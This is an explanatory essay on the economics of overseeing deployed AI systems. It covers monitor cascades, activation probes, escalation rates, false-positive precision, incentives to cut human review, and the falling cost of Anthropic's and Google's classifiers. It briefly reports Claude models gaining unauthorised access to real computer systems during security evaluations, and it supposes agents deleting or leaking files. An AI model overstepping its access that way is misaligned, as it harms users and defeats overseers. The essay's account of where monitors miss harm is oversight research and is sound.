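# How inference and review costs limit how much oversight deployed AI systems receive

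## What overseeing a deployed AI system involves and what it costs

Overseeing a deployed AI system means having people or machines check what it does while customers use it, with the power to act on what they find. The developer of a chatbot may want to know whether someone is getting help with a weapon. The developer of an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by running software, sending email or editing files) may want to know whether it has begun deleting things that nobody asked it to delete. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. This definition places oversight inside organisations that must meet economic as well as regulatory requirements.

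An automated check uses computing that the developer could otherwise sell, and a human check takes minutes of paid time, so the oversight budget largely determines how much of a deployed system's behaviour anyone looks at. People disagree about how that budget will change. Competition may push developers to cut it, or automated checks may become so cheap that there is little to save by cutting them. Computing may also matter less than it seems, because the scarce resource is the attention of people who can judge hard cases.

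### One exchange, from answer to review

On a large service, after a user asks for something and the model answers, a monitor scores the exchange. A monitor is any automated system that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and scores them for harm. The developer picks a threshold, and the monitor raises a flag when a score exceeds it, to signal that the exchange looks harmful.

The first monitor checks everything, so it has to be cheap to run. It is often a classifier, a model trained to sort content into allowed and not allowed. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that to build a traditional classifier, OpenAI's staff curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content. The classifier learns the difference from these examples without being given the written policy. A probe is even cheaper. It is a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, internal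 numbers the model has already computed while answering, so it adds very little computing of its own. But activations differ between models, so the developer has to train a new probe for each one.

Suspicious exchanges go to a more expensive monitor, typically a language model that reads the exchange against the written rules and reasons about it before giving a verdict. This arrangement, in which a cheap check screens everything and passes on only suspicious items, is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Viola and Jones on finding objects in images, where a layer that needed little computation rejected the great majority of negatives and left the heavier computation for the uncertain cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a chatbot.

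The escalation rate is the share of items that one stage passes to the next. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for signs that a model had reached the internet. The first scan looked for simple traces such as web addresses and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading, an escalation rate of 1.9%.

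Human review is the last step, in which a person reads a flagged or sampled item and decides what to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, describes a deployed product with this kind of review chain. A fast classifier scans all conversations only to pick out those that touch on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. These go to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to classify the response against a list of threats and block it if it counts as high risk. People are seldom involved. Accounts that reach set risk thresholds may get deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", manual review, after which the company can restrict or ban the account. The human reviewer is therefore judging a customer's pattern of behaviour, which takes longer than judging one answer.

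### Checking before and checking after

Blocking monitoring checks an output or action before it takes effect, while the developer can still stop it. Offline monitoring checks it afterward. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how companies use offline monitoring on agents that do the companies' internal work. Monitors flag transcripts of actions the agents have already taken, then human reviewers judge the flags and choose a response.

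Whether a monitor is blocking or offline affects how much it costs to run. A blocking monitor makes the user wait, so it has to be fast, and it must read every action it is supposed to guard against. An offline monitor can run more slowly and doesn't have to read all the traffic. The share the developer chooses to check is called the sampling rate.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company moved part of its oversight from reviewing transcripts afterwards to monitoring in real time. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It then deployed a classifier that detects an attempt to break out of a test environment, blocks the action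 before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

A middle course is to run a monitor alongside the agent's work without delaying it. OpenAI does this in Astra to detect misaligned behaviour, meaning actions outside what the user intended. The monitor can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious, though OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. It does not run on one of the company's programming interfaces. A system's coverage is the share of its traffic that at least one monitor reads.

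### The cost formula

For a chain with two automated stages and a human one, the cost is

C = N(c1 + e1·c2 + e2·h)

Here N is the number of exchanges, c1 and c2 are the costs per exchange of the first, cheap monitor and the second, expensive one, and h is the cost of one human review. e1 and e2 are the shares of all exchanges that reach the second monitor and a human reviewer, respectively. If the first monitor escalates 2% of exchanges and the second escalates 2.5% of those, then e1 is 0.02 and e2 is 0.02 × 0.025 = 0.0005.

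*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents, gives real prices for the machine part of this formula. Its first stage is simple pattern matching, which the paper counts as free, and its second is a language model that costs $0.0003 for each step of an agent's work. Pattern matching settled 74.2% of steps, which cut the cost by the same share. When the rate of misbehaviour rose from 1% to 20%, the share of steps sent to the model rose only from 25.1% to 26.9%. At the 1% rate, nearly all the steps the model checked were therefore harmless, so a cascade like this spends most of its money on innocent work that looks doubtful.

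The cost of monitoring each item depends on how much the monitor reads and writes. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures both in tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Reading each message once has a modest cost, but if the monitor rereads the whole conversation at every new message, the cost grows with the square of the number of messages. Letting the monitor reason at length multiplies what it writes by ten to a hundred. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, lists OpenAI's small safety model *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* at 7.5 cents per million tokens read and 30 cents per million written. At that price, reading a 2,000-token exchange and writing a 200-token verdict costs about $0.0002.

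In the illustrative example below, a service handles one billion exchanges a day and sends 2% of them to a second monitor at that price. People review one exchange in 2,000, spending five minutes on each and earning $20 an hour. I assume the first monitor costs one hundredth as much as the second, which is a guess.

| Stage | Exchanges a day | Cost of each | Cost a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
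| Cheap monitor | 1,000,000,000 | $0.000002 | $2,000 |
| Dearer monitor | 20,000,000 | $0.00021 | $4,200 |
| Human review | 500,000 | $1.67 | $833,000 |

The 500,000 reviews take about 41,700 hours a day, which requires about 5,200 reviewers working eight-hour days and costs about $304 million a year. The two monitors together account for less than 1% of the total cost. Having the more expensive monitor read all one billion exchanges would cost $210,000 a day, a quarter of the reviewers' wages. One human review costs as much as about 8,000 machine readings.

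These proportions apply to short chats and a small monitor. If an agent instead works through 100 messages of 1,000 tokens each, and the monitor rereads everything at every message, the monitor reads about 5 million tokens. This costs 38 cents at the same price and nearly $4 with a model ten times as expensive. The higher figure is more than twice the cost of a five-minute review, though no one could read such a transcript properly in five minutes. Developers usually express the computing used for monitoring as inference overhead, a percentage of the computing used to produce the answers. Actual figures vary widely, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says only that the misalignment monitoring of Astra has a "significant compute cost".

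The formula covers only running costs. Writing the policies, labeling the training examples and testing the monitors also cost money, whether traffic is high or low.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 1,000 of the billion daily exchanges are harmful, a base rate of one in a million. Suppose also that the chain's recall, the share of harmful exchanges it catches, is 90%. Then 900 of the 500,000 flags that reach people are correct, so precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 0.18%. A reviewer who checks 96 flags a day would find a harmful exchange about once every six working days, and each one found would cost about $926 in wages.

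This is not a bad monitor. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless exchanges that it flags, is only 0.05%. The trouble is that harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones a million to one, so a tiny error rate on the harmless side swamps the real cases. With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and b for the base rate,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

and when b is very small, f decides almost everything. For half the flags in the example to be right, the monitors could wrongly flag only 900 exchanges out of a billion.

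A monitor's precision is much higher when the harm is more common. OpenAI has estimated that 99.9534% of the outputs of GPT-5.4 Thinking, an earlier model, do not violate its harassment policy before any other safeguard acts, which leaves about one violation in 2,100 outputs. At that rate, a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate as in the example would have a precision of about 46%. A precision figure therefore means little without the base rate. This is a reason for caution with published test results, because, as Pramod and colleagues point out, harmful cases make up a far larger share of a benchmark than of real traffic. They report recall at a false-positive rate of up to 10%, which is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but a 10% rate on a billion exchanges a day would mean 100 million wrong flags.

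Real searches for rare harms also involve reviewing many transcripts to flag a few. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company had a Claude model reread those chats for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, roughly nine in a million, and 757 of those came from Anthropic's own teams.

### Four ways to spend less

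A developer can reduce the cost of review by checking fewer items. In the example, reading one exchange in ten cuts the yearly cost from $304 million to $30 million, but it also cuts the number of harmful exchanges caught each day from 900 to about 90. The developer also can't block harmful exchanges among the other nine tenths, because no monitor has read them.

A developer can use a cheaper monitor. With short chats this saves very little, because computing is a small part of the cost, and it can raise the total. If a cheaper second monitor sent twice as many exchanges to people, the developer would save at most $4,200 a day on computing and spend another $833,000 on reviewers. The saving is significant for long agent transcripts, but developers usually get it by showing the monitor less of the conversation. A monitor that sees one message at a time cannot recognise harm that only becomes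 apparent across several. Cheaper monitors can still perform well. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its reasoning model, though the developer then has to pay for labelling and for retraining whenever the policy changes.

Raising the threshold for a flag best suits a developer with a fixed number of reviewers. As Pramod and colleagues describe it, review capacity determines how many flags a developer can handle, and that number determines the threshold. Suppose the developer raises the threshold until flags fall by half and recall drops from 90% to 70%. It saves $152 million a year but misses another 200 harmful exchanges every day. Precision rises from 0.18% to 0.28%, so a manager who tracked only precision would see an improvement. The developer also has a reason to raise the threshold to keep customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)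 warns users that the model's extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, and a customer whose work keeps stopping may leave. When a monitor blocks automatically, a false positive costs money even if no one reviews it.

The remaining way to cut the cost is to shorten each review. At two minutes instead of five, the yearly bill falls to about $122 million, but reviewers become less accurate, especially on the cases that needed the full five minutes. If hurried reviewers dismissed one real case in five, monitors and reviewers together would find 720 harmful exchanges a day instead of 900. The usual measures would not show this loss, because coverage, escalation rates and the monitors' own recall would stay the same.

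### How far the comparison with social media holds

Social media companies have had to make these same choices for years, so they are an obvious precedent for such budgets. Vice's *The Impossible Job*, a 2018 investigation of Facebook, reported that two billion users made billions of posts a day. Software or other users flagged suspect posts, and about 7,500 moderators reviewed more than 10 million of them a week. Even if every moderator spent a full 40-hour week reviewing, that left less than two minutes for each post. The company aimed for an error rate below 1% and, by Vice's estimate, still made tens of thousands of mistakes a day. The worked example above requires a workforce of similar size, about 7,300 reviewers, to cover seven days a week with people who work five.

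The division of labour is similar too. According to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), classifiers now screen content first on almost all major platforms, and people mostly handle edge cases and appeals or label training data. In both industries, the company that pays for the checking would often rather avoid its consequences. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, written for Tech Policy Press by members of the independent board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes platforms as ambivalent about moderation and inclined to allow as few restraints as they can.

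The largest difference between overseeing an AI model and moderating a social media platform is who makes the content. People write most of what appears on Instagram, whereas an AI model composes its own answers, as Tech Policy Press' *AI's Content Moderation Moment Is Here* observes. This gives an AI developer tools that a platform lacks. It can train the model to refuse, run probes on the model's activations, and check a request before the model answers. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) found that the rules of generative AI tools govern both what users put in and what the tools produce. As a model gets better at refusing, harmful outputs become rarer, and a larger share of the flags sent to reviewers are wrong.

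The comparison with platforms is even weaker for agents. A platform that finds a bad post after six hours can still take it down before more people see it, but if an agent sends a customer's files to a stranger, no later review can undo that. Offline checking, which is tolerable for many kinds of post, is therefore less useful for agents, and the cheaper options in the formula lead to more harm than the platforms' experience would suggest.

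Privacy also makes harmful chatbot conversations harder to find. In 2018, Facebook's software was good at finding nudity and spam, but it found only 38% of the hate speech that the company removed; users reported the rest. A private conversation with a chatbot has no bystanders, and a user who wanted the harmful answer will not report it. The study of generative AI tools also found that their policies gave little detail about how to report a problem. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer retains none of their data, which can leave a reviewer with little to read afterwards. Facebook acknowledged to Vice that journalists found rule-breaking posts that its systems had missed, but journalists have no comparable way to find a private conversation that a developer's monitors skipped.

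## The case that cost pressure will reduce oversight

A company that halved the human review in the example above would immediately start saving $152 million a year. The extra harm would come later, and much of it would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. People who expect cost pressure to reduce oversight need only assume that companies respond to their own costs, not that they are careless or dishonest.

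Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put the case most forcefully. They argue that the work of AI agents is getting cheaper very fast while checking it still takes human time, and that budgets for checking fall towards the lowest feasible level if nobody makes companies pay for failures they didn't check for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of evidence on AI risks, is more cautious and says that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harms. Both reason from incentives and don't measure what developers spend on oversight.

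### What a firm would pay for and what society would

Let x be the amount a developer spends on oversight in a year, and H(x) the number of harms that still get through. H falls as x rises, but each extra dollar prevents fewer harms than the one before. D is the damage that one harm does to everyone affected, in dollars. θ (theta) is the share of this damage that the developer ends up paying for itself, through lost customers, fines, lawsuits or repairs. The developer's total cost is x + θ·D·H(x), which is lowest where

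θ·D·(−H′(x)) = 1

Here −H′(x) is the number of harms that one more dollar would prevent, so the left side is what that dollar saves the developer. Society's total cost is x + D·H(x), which is lowest where

D·(−H′(x)) = 1

Economists call these first-order conditions, and the only difference between them is θ. Whenever θ is below one, the developer stops spending too early.

Suppose that ten reviewers cost $500,000 a year and prevent 20 harms. Each harm costs society $100,000, of which the firm bears $10,000, so θ is 0.1. The reviewers save society $2 million a year but save the firm only $200,000. Employing them therefore leaves the firm $300,000 a year worse off, so it cuts them. Preventing each harm costs $25,000, so the firm would keep the reviewers if it bore more than a quarter of the damage.

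The firm might not cut all ten reviewers. If two of them handled the most obvious cases and caught 12 of the 20 harms, they would cost $100,000 and save the firm $120,000, so it would keep them. It would cut the other eight, even though the harms they catch would cost society $800,000, twice their wages.

The gap can be wide even at a firm that spends a lot on oversight. Suppose 1,000 harms a year would occur with no oversight, and each extra $1 million halves the number that remain. With the same D and θ, spending $6.1 million would be best for society and would leave about 14 harms a year, but the firm stops at $2.8 million, which leaves about 144.

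Catalini and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for companies that deploy AI agents, and add another reason for underspending. One company's checking produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that other companies can use, so the company that pays for it gets only a small part of the benefit. In their model, a company also spends less on checking as its agents become better behaved. This is reasonable in itself, because the level of spending that is best for society also falls when agents cause less harm.

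These conditions describe the level that oversight spending eventually reaches, but getting there may take time. A young company with plenty of investors' money can spend far more on oversight than its own potential losses justify, out of conviction or caution. Cost pressure would then push that spending down towards the level that is best for the firm.

### Why checking everything is not the standard

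Even an overseer who cared about everyone's losses would leave some things unchecked, so a low rate of checking does not prove that a company has cut too far. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, asked how many offences a society should permit, and looked for the level of enforcement that minimises the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. Catching nearly everyone can cost more than the offences it prevents. More damaging offences justify a higher chance of conviction, and American figures for seven felonies broadly fitted that pattern. By the same logic, OpenAI's extra screening of conversations about biology and cybersecurity can be a sensible use of a limited budget.

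Becker also explained why spending on detection tends to get cut. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, a 5% chance of a $2,000 fine deters them as well as a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine, and the authorities need to catch only half as many people. Becker thought this could easily create "continuous political pressure" to spend little on police and punish offenders harshly when they are caught.

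Less detection means more harm when penalties can't rise to compensate, and an AI developer has less room to raise them. The heaviest penalty it can impose by itself is usually to close an account, and a determined user can open another. A penalty also doesn't deter an agent from deleting the wrong files by mistake.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) analyzes a related problem in auditing, for two parties who share a risk. A firm knows what it has earned, but its lender can learn this only through a costly audit. Under the best fixed rule, the firm owes a set sum, and the lender audits it only when it says it can't pay. Insurance with a deductible works in much the same way, since small losses go unclaimed and the insurer examines the damage only after a claim. Townsend also showed that random audits can leave both sides better off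 than a fixed rule.

An insurer can save money by checking for damage only when a policyholder files a claim, because someone with a burnt kitchen has a reason to file one. A chatbot user who wanted a harmful answer has no reason to report it, so the developer has to pay to search for such answers.

### What widens the gap

θ is smallest when the victims have no dealings with the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an AI system that someone uses to make intimate images of another person without consent. The person in the image bears the psychological and social costs and may never have used the product. The report adds that incentives also weaken when harm is spread thinly over many people, arrives late or is hard to trace to its source.

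*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that decides how much capable AI to deploy when the AI may cause a security breach. Fear of its own losses can lead the firm to deploy less than it would if breaches were impossible. If outsiders bear some of the losses, that reduced level may still be more than is best for society.

Missed harms also have to be noticed before they can cost the company anything. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions respond only to the errors they observe. Suppose a service handles a million items a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. If its checks catch 90% of these, it records 900 harms and misses 100. If traffic then doubles, bringing the harmful items to 2,000, and the catch rate falls to 45%, the service still records 900 harms. A manager watching that monthly count would see no change, although the service now misses 1,100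 harms.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that when an employer rewards the part of a job it can measure, workers can neglect the parts it can't. Production workers paid by the piece may turn out more pieces of worse quality, and teachers rewarded for test scores may neglect curiosity and clear writing. Oversight has the same problem, because cost and speed are easy to measure and missed harms are not. If a company rewards its safety managers for lower costs and its reviewers for closing cases quickly, it will tend to get both, but with less accurate oversight.

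A company could, however, use Holmstrom and Milgrom's result to decide how to manage review. When the unmeasured part of a job matters, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus for the measured part. The employer can also give the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. For instance, a company could have a separate team re-examine closed cases with no target for speed. The gap therefore depends partly on how a company manages review, as well as on how much it spends.

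Growth in traffic puts pressure on any budget that grows more slowly. In Naito's model, review is substantive only while the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs stays within the reviewers' available time. Suppose the total load grows at a yearly rate g. Multiplying capacity by k and then holding it there postpones the moment of overload by

ln(k) / ln(1 + g) years

If the load grows 30% a year, doubling capacity delays the point when the load exceeds capacity by 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the load delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, because halving the rate to 15% nearly doubles the time left.

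Naito discusses patent offices, courts and scientific journals, which cannot easily control how much people send them. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. An AI developer is in a better position because more traffic usually brings more revenue, which can fund more review, and in Naito's algebra capacity keeps up if it grows as fast as the load. But prices can fall while traffic rises. If traffic doubles and the price of an exchange halves, revenue stays the same, while the cost of human review in the earlier example rises from $304 million to $608 million. To keep that cost from rising, the company has to halve either the share of exchanges that people review or the time they spend on each one.

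A developer that spends less on oversight can use the savings to undercut its competitors. Suppose two developers sell the same work for $1.00, and each spends 90 cents to produce it, including 5 cents on oversight. If one drops the oversight and cuts its price to 96 cents, it earns 11 cents on each sale instead of 10, and it takes customers from its rival as long as buyers can't see the difference. Catalini and colleagues expect a market like this for AI agents, in which buyers can't tell carefully checked work from reckless work, so the cheaper work crowds out the better work. They describe a similar trap between countries, where any country that slows down for safety loses ground to one that does not.

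Developers compete on speed as well as price. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. The report also notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, which would be unexpected if they were only racing each other, though there is little evidence on whether the measures work over the long term.

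### Review that survives on paper

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The paper is about AI systems that carry out AI research, but the definition also applies to a chatbot or a customer's agent. It treats oversight capacity separately, because a company may have the staff and tools to check something and still not check it, either to save money or through negligence.

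Automation can widen or narrow this gap. Automated researchers produce more code and more decisions that need review, and a company that relies on them may employ fewer people who could do that review. But AI agents leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor the agents continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. More capable systems may also make fewer mistakes.

The gap is harder to measure because people disagree about how much oversight a system needs. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on changes in the need rather than its absolute level. The disagreement can be large. Under the two first-order conditions, a firm that spends $2.8 million has no gap by its own standard but a $3.3 million gap by society's.

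A company can also keep the review step but leave reviewers unable to do it properly. Customers and regulators will notice if it dismisses all its reviewers, but they are much less likely to notice if it gives each reviewer 30 seconds per case. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person formally approves a decision but cannot in practice judge it independently, perhaps because they have no time, no access to the evidence or no authority to object. Their article is a perspective piece and gives no estimate of how common this is.

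*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, similarly distinguishes "ceremonial" from substantive review. It also identifies the cost of acting on a reviewer's findings, which the formula in the previous section left out. If a reviewer stops a large customer's task, the company may lose revenue even when the reviewer is right. A company unwilling to accept that loss can pay for plenty of review and still get little oversight.

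The damage may stay hidden for a long time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overseers can be overwhelmed well before any particular failure gets past them. There is some evidence from patent offices that review gets worse when reviewers have less time. Naito cites research finding that examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application searched less and granted more patents, and that those patents were less valid on average.

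Kasneci and Kasneci propose minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions and suggest ways to check whether review is real. A company can record the average time spent on a case, or plant known errors and count how many its reviewers catch. Planted errors are especially useful because they let the company measure misses that would otherwise go unnoticed.

### Why a firm may still pay for oversight

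The argument depends on θ being small, and reputation can make it much larger. In the example of the ten reviewers, if one missed harm in 20 became a public scandal that cost the firm $500,000 in lost business, the expected cost of each missed harm would rise by $25,000, from $10,000 to $35,000. The reviewers would then save the firm $700,000 a year, which is more than their wages, so it would keep them. Liability can also raise θ where courts or insurers put a price on failure. Catalini and colleagues think companies would then compete on their ability to guarantee an agent's work and pay when it goes wrong. Reputation and liability have these effects only if someone discovers the harm and traces it to the company.

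Some oversight also makes the product better. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, tested this on Twitter by reporting randomly chosen hateful posts, which made the platform more likely to remove them. The users who had written the posts were no less active afterwards. But among users who had often been attacked in hateful replies, reporting raised time on the platform by 13 minutes a week, or 13%, according to ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022). More time on the platform means more advertising revenue, so the company had a financial reason to moderate. A later abstract of the study, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022), adds that moderation can serve both profit and welfare if the harm outside the platform is small.

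A platform may even moderate when society would be better off if it didn't. *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models users who enjoy posting their own opinions and dislike reading more extreme ones. Removing the most extreme posts loses the platform some users and attracts others. In this model, a profit-seeking platform is always more likely to moderate than a planner who maximises everyone's welfare.

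How strictly a platform moderates depends on who pays for it. A platform funded by advertising earns money from every user it keeps, so it is less strict than a social planner would be. A platform funded by subscriptions is stricter, because its users will pay more for a more pleasant feed. It also gains from better moderation technology, which the advertising platform may not. Madio and Quinn (2025), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, likewise find that an advertising platform can moderate too little or too much, and that it is likely to moderate too little when advertisers and users both favour unsafe content.

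These results should be encouraging for AI services that charge their users, but only for some kinds of harm. In Liu and colleagues' model, the people bothered by extreme content are users, who can leave the platform. The closest AI equivalent is an agent that wrecks a customer's files. The customer notices, complains and may cancel, so the developer has a strong commercial reason to prevent it. But when a scammer uses a chatbot to cheat someone, the victim has no subscription to cancel. If the economic argument is right, developers under cost pressure will keep their checks for harm to customers and cut their checks for harm to other people.

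Competition can also push safety spending up. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Each firm pays for its own chatbot's accidents, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and lets it win business from its rivals. The firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. Competition had the opposite effect in the price war above because the developer that dropped its oversight left others to bear the cost of accidents.

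The same model's results are less reassuring for the provider, which represents an AI developer. Its safety work benefits every firm that uses its AI model, but the fees it negotiates return only part of that benefit, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole. It may still underinvest when Tsoy makes it liable for accidents. This investment is mainly extra safety training, and Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. A catastrophe could do more damage than any company could pay for, so the developer would bear only a small share of the loss even under strict liability.

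## The case that automated monitoring is becoming cheap enough to cover everything

Cost pressure can reduce oversight only if cutting it saves enough money to matter. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computing, and a monitor prevents harms that would cost society $50 million. A monitor that adds 24% to the computing bill pays for itself only if the developer would bear at least 48% of the damage, while one that adds 1% pays for itself if the developer would bear at least 2%.

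The cost of running Anthropic's monitors for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fell over about a year. This is the best evidence for the view that developers will soon be able to afford automated checks on all their traffic. On this view, companies won't need to become more conscientious, because cutting a monitor will save too little money to be worth doing.

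### From 24% to 1%

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers (2025) were two monitors, one that read the user's request and one that read the model's answer. Either could block the exchange. They were named after a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed. Under these rules, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most strictly controlled chemical weapons. A language model wrote training examples from the rules, so people did not have to collect them.

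Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. According to Anthropic, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but it raised computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) then changed the design in three steps and measured the cost of each. The first step replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it, because some answers look harmless on their own. People hired to break the system found serious failures about half as often per attempt, but computing costs rose by 50% because a larger model now had to read the answers.

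The second change was a cascade, in which a small model read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a larger model that cost about three times as much to run. Flagged exchanges went to the larger model instead of being refused, so the small model could raise many false alarms without annoying users. This system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but a newer, more efficient version of the larger model cut costs threefold by itself, so the cascade contributed less than a factor of two.

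The cascade saved so little because the small model still had to read every exchange. If the larger model costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs about 0.33, and using the larger one on a tenth of the traffic adds an average of 0.1 per exchange. The small model therefore accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost, and any further large saving had to come from that first stage.

So the third change was to put a probe there. In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. This kind of combination, called an ensemble, works best when its members make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two separate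 classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

The researchers tested this system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, alongside the live service. The system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal, so the second stage cleared more than 99% of what the probe passed to it.

| System | Computing (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures found per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
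| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The paper reports a 40-fold saving for the final system relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of any in the table. Compared with the 2025 design, the saving is about 29-fold. That would cut the 2025 design's 23.7% of added computing to about 0.8%, consistent with the roughly 1% Anthropic reports for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Because Opus 4.0 is a large and expensive model, the same classifier would add a larger percentage to the cost of running a cheaper one.

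The improvement in refusals is less clear. The rate fell from 0.38% in the original 2025 results to 0.05%, but the 2025 design refused only 0.073% when the researchers retested it with thresholds set for this comparison. Much of the fall may therefore come from the choice of threshold. The final system also refused slightly more real traffic than the two versions before it.

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one serious failure, which the researchers define as an attack that gets usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack worked on all eight. This is good evidence that the cheap system is not much weaker than the expensive ones, but not enough to show that it is stronger, because the exchange classifier had only two serious failures in 226,000 attempts.

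### Why a probe costs almost nothing

At each of its layers, a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies these numbers by weights it has learned and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per number. *Constitutional Classifiers++* works through the example of a model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A probe that reads every layer needs

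2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate monitor can't use those numbers and has to process the text from the beginning. A language model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small monitor with 4 billion parameters needs

2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

This is about 21,000 times as many operations as the probe needs. By the same rule, the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 54 billion operations to process the token. The small monitor would add about 15% to that computation, while the probe would add less than 0.001%.

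*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested whether such simple probes are much less accurate than text monitors by running both on the same responses from a 32-billion-parameter model. The best text monitor needed about 760,000 times as much added computing as a probe that averages its scores over a moving stretch of text. The ratio is larger than in the example above because this probe reads only one layer.

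The text monitor was somewhat more accurate. Given one harmful and one harmless response chosen at random, it scored the harmful one higher 99.6% of the time, against 97.1% for the probe. When the monitors had to raise an alarm while the model was still writing, the text monitor caught 95% of harmful responses and the probe 91%, but the probe raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe responses, compared with 5.8% for the text monitor.

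The probe's threshold did not carry over well to new text. Guan and colleagues set each threshold on one group of complete responses so that it would flag 1% of the safe ones, then applied it to another group. In the second group, the probe flagged 6.8% of the safe responses and the text monitor flagged 2.1%. In a cascade, an error like the probe's would make the second stage cost nearly seven times what the developer had planned. The developer can correct this by adjusting the threshold on real traffic, but some harmful exchanges would then score too low to reach the second stage.

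### Three more ways to reuse the model's work

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are a harder problem than weapons questions because they closely resemble legitimate requests from programmers and security staff. The probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as monitors based on language models.

At first the probes failed on long prompts. The simplest design averages its scores over the whole text, so a single harmful sentence inside hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code barely changes the result. This design missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. The researchers fixed the problem with a design that scores each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest score. It missed only 3% of attacks in long prompts, although they had trained it only on short ones. Training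 an older design on long prompts also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

The researchers then built a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases in both directions and passes only the uncertain ones to a language model. One version made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small language model, did alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the safer conclusion is that the cascade was about as accurate as Flash. It also did better with Flash as its second stage than with the larger and more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google has since deployed probes for this purpose in public versions of Gemini.

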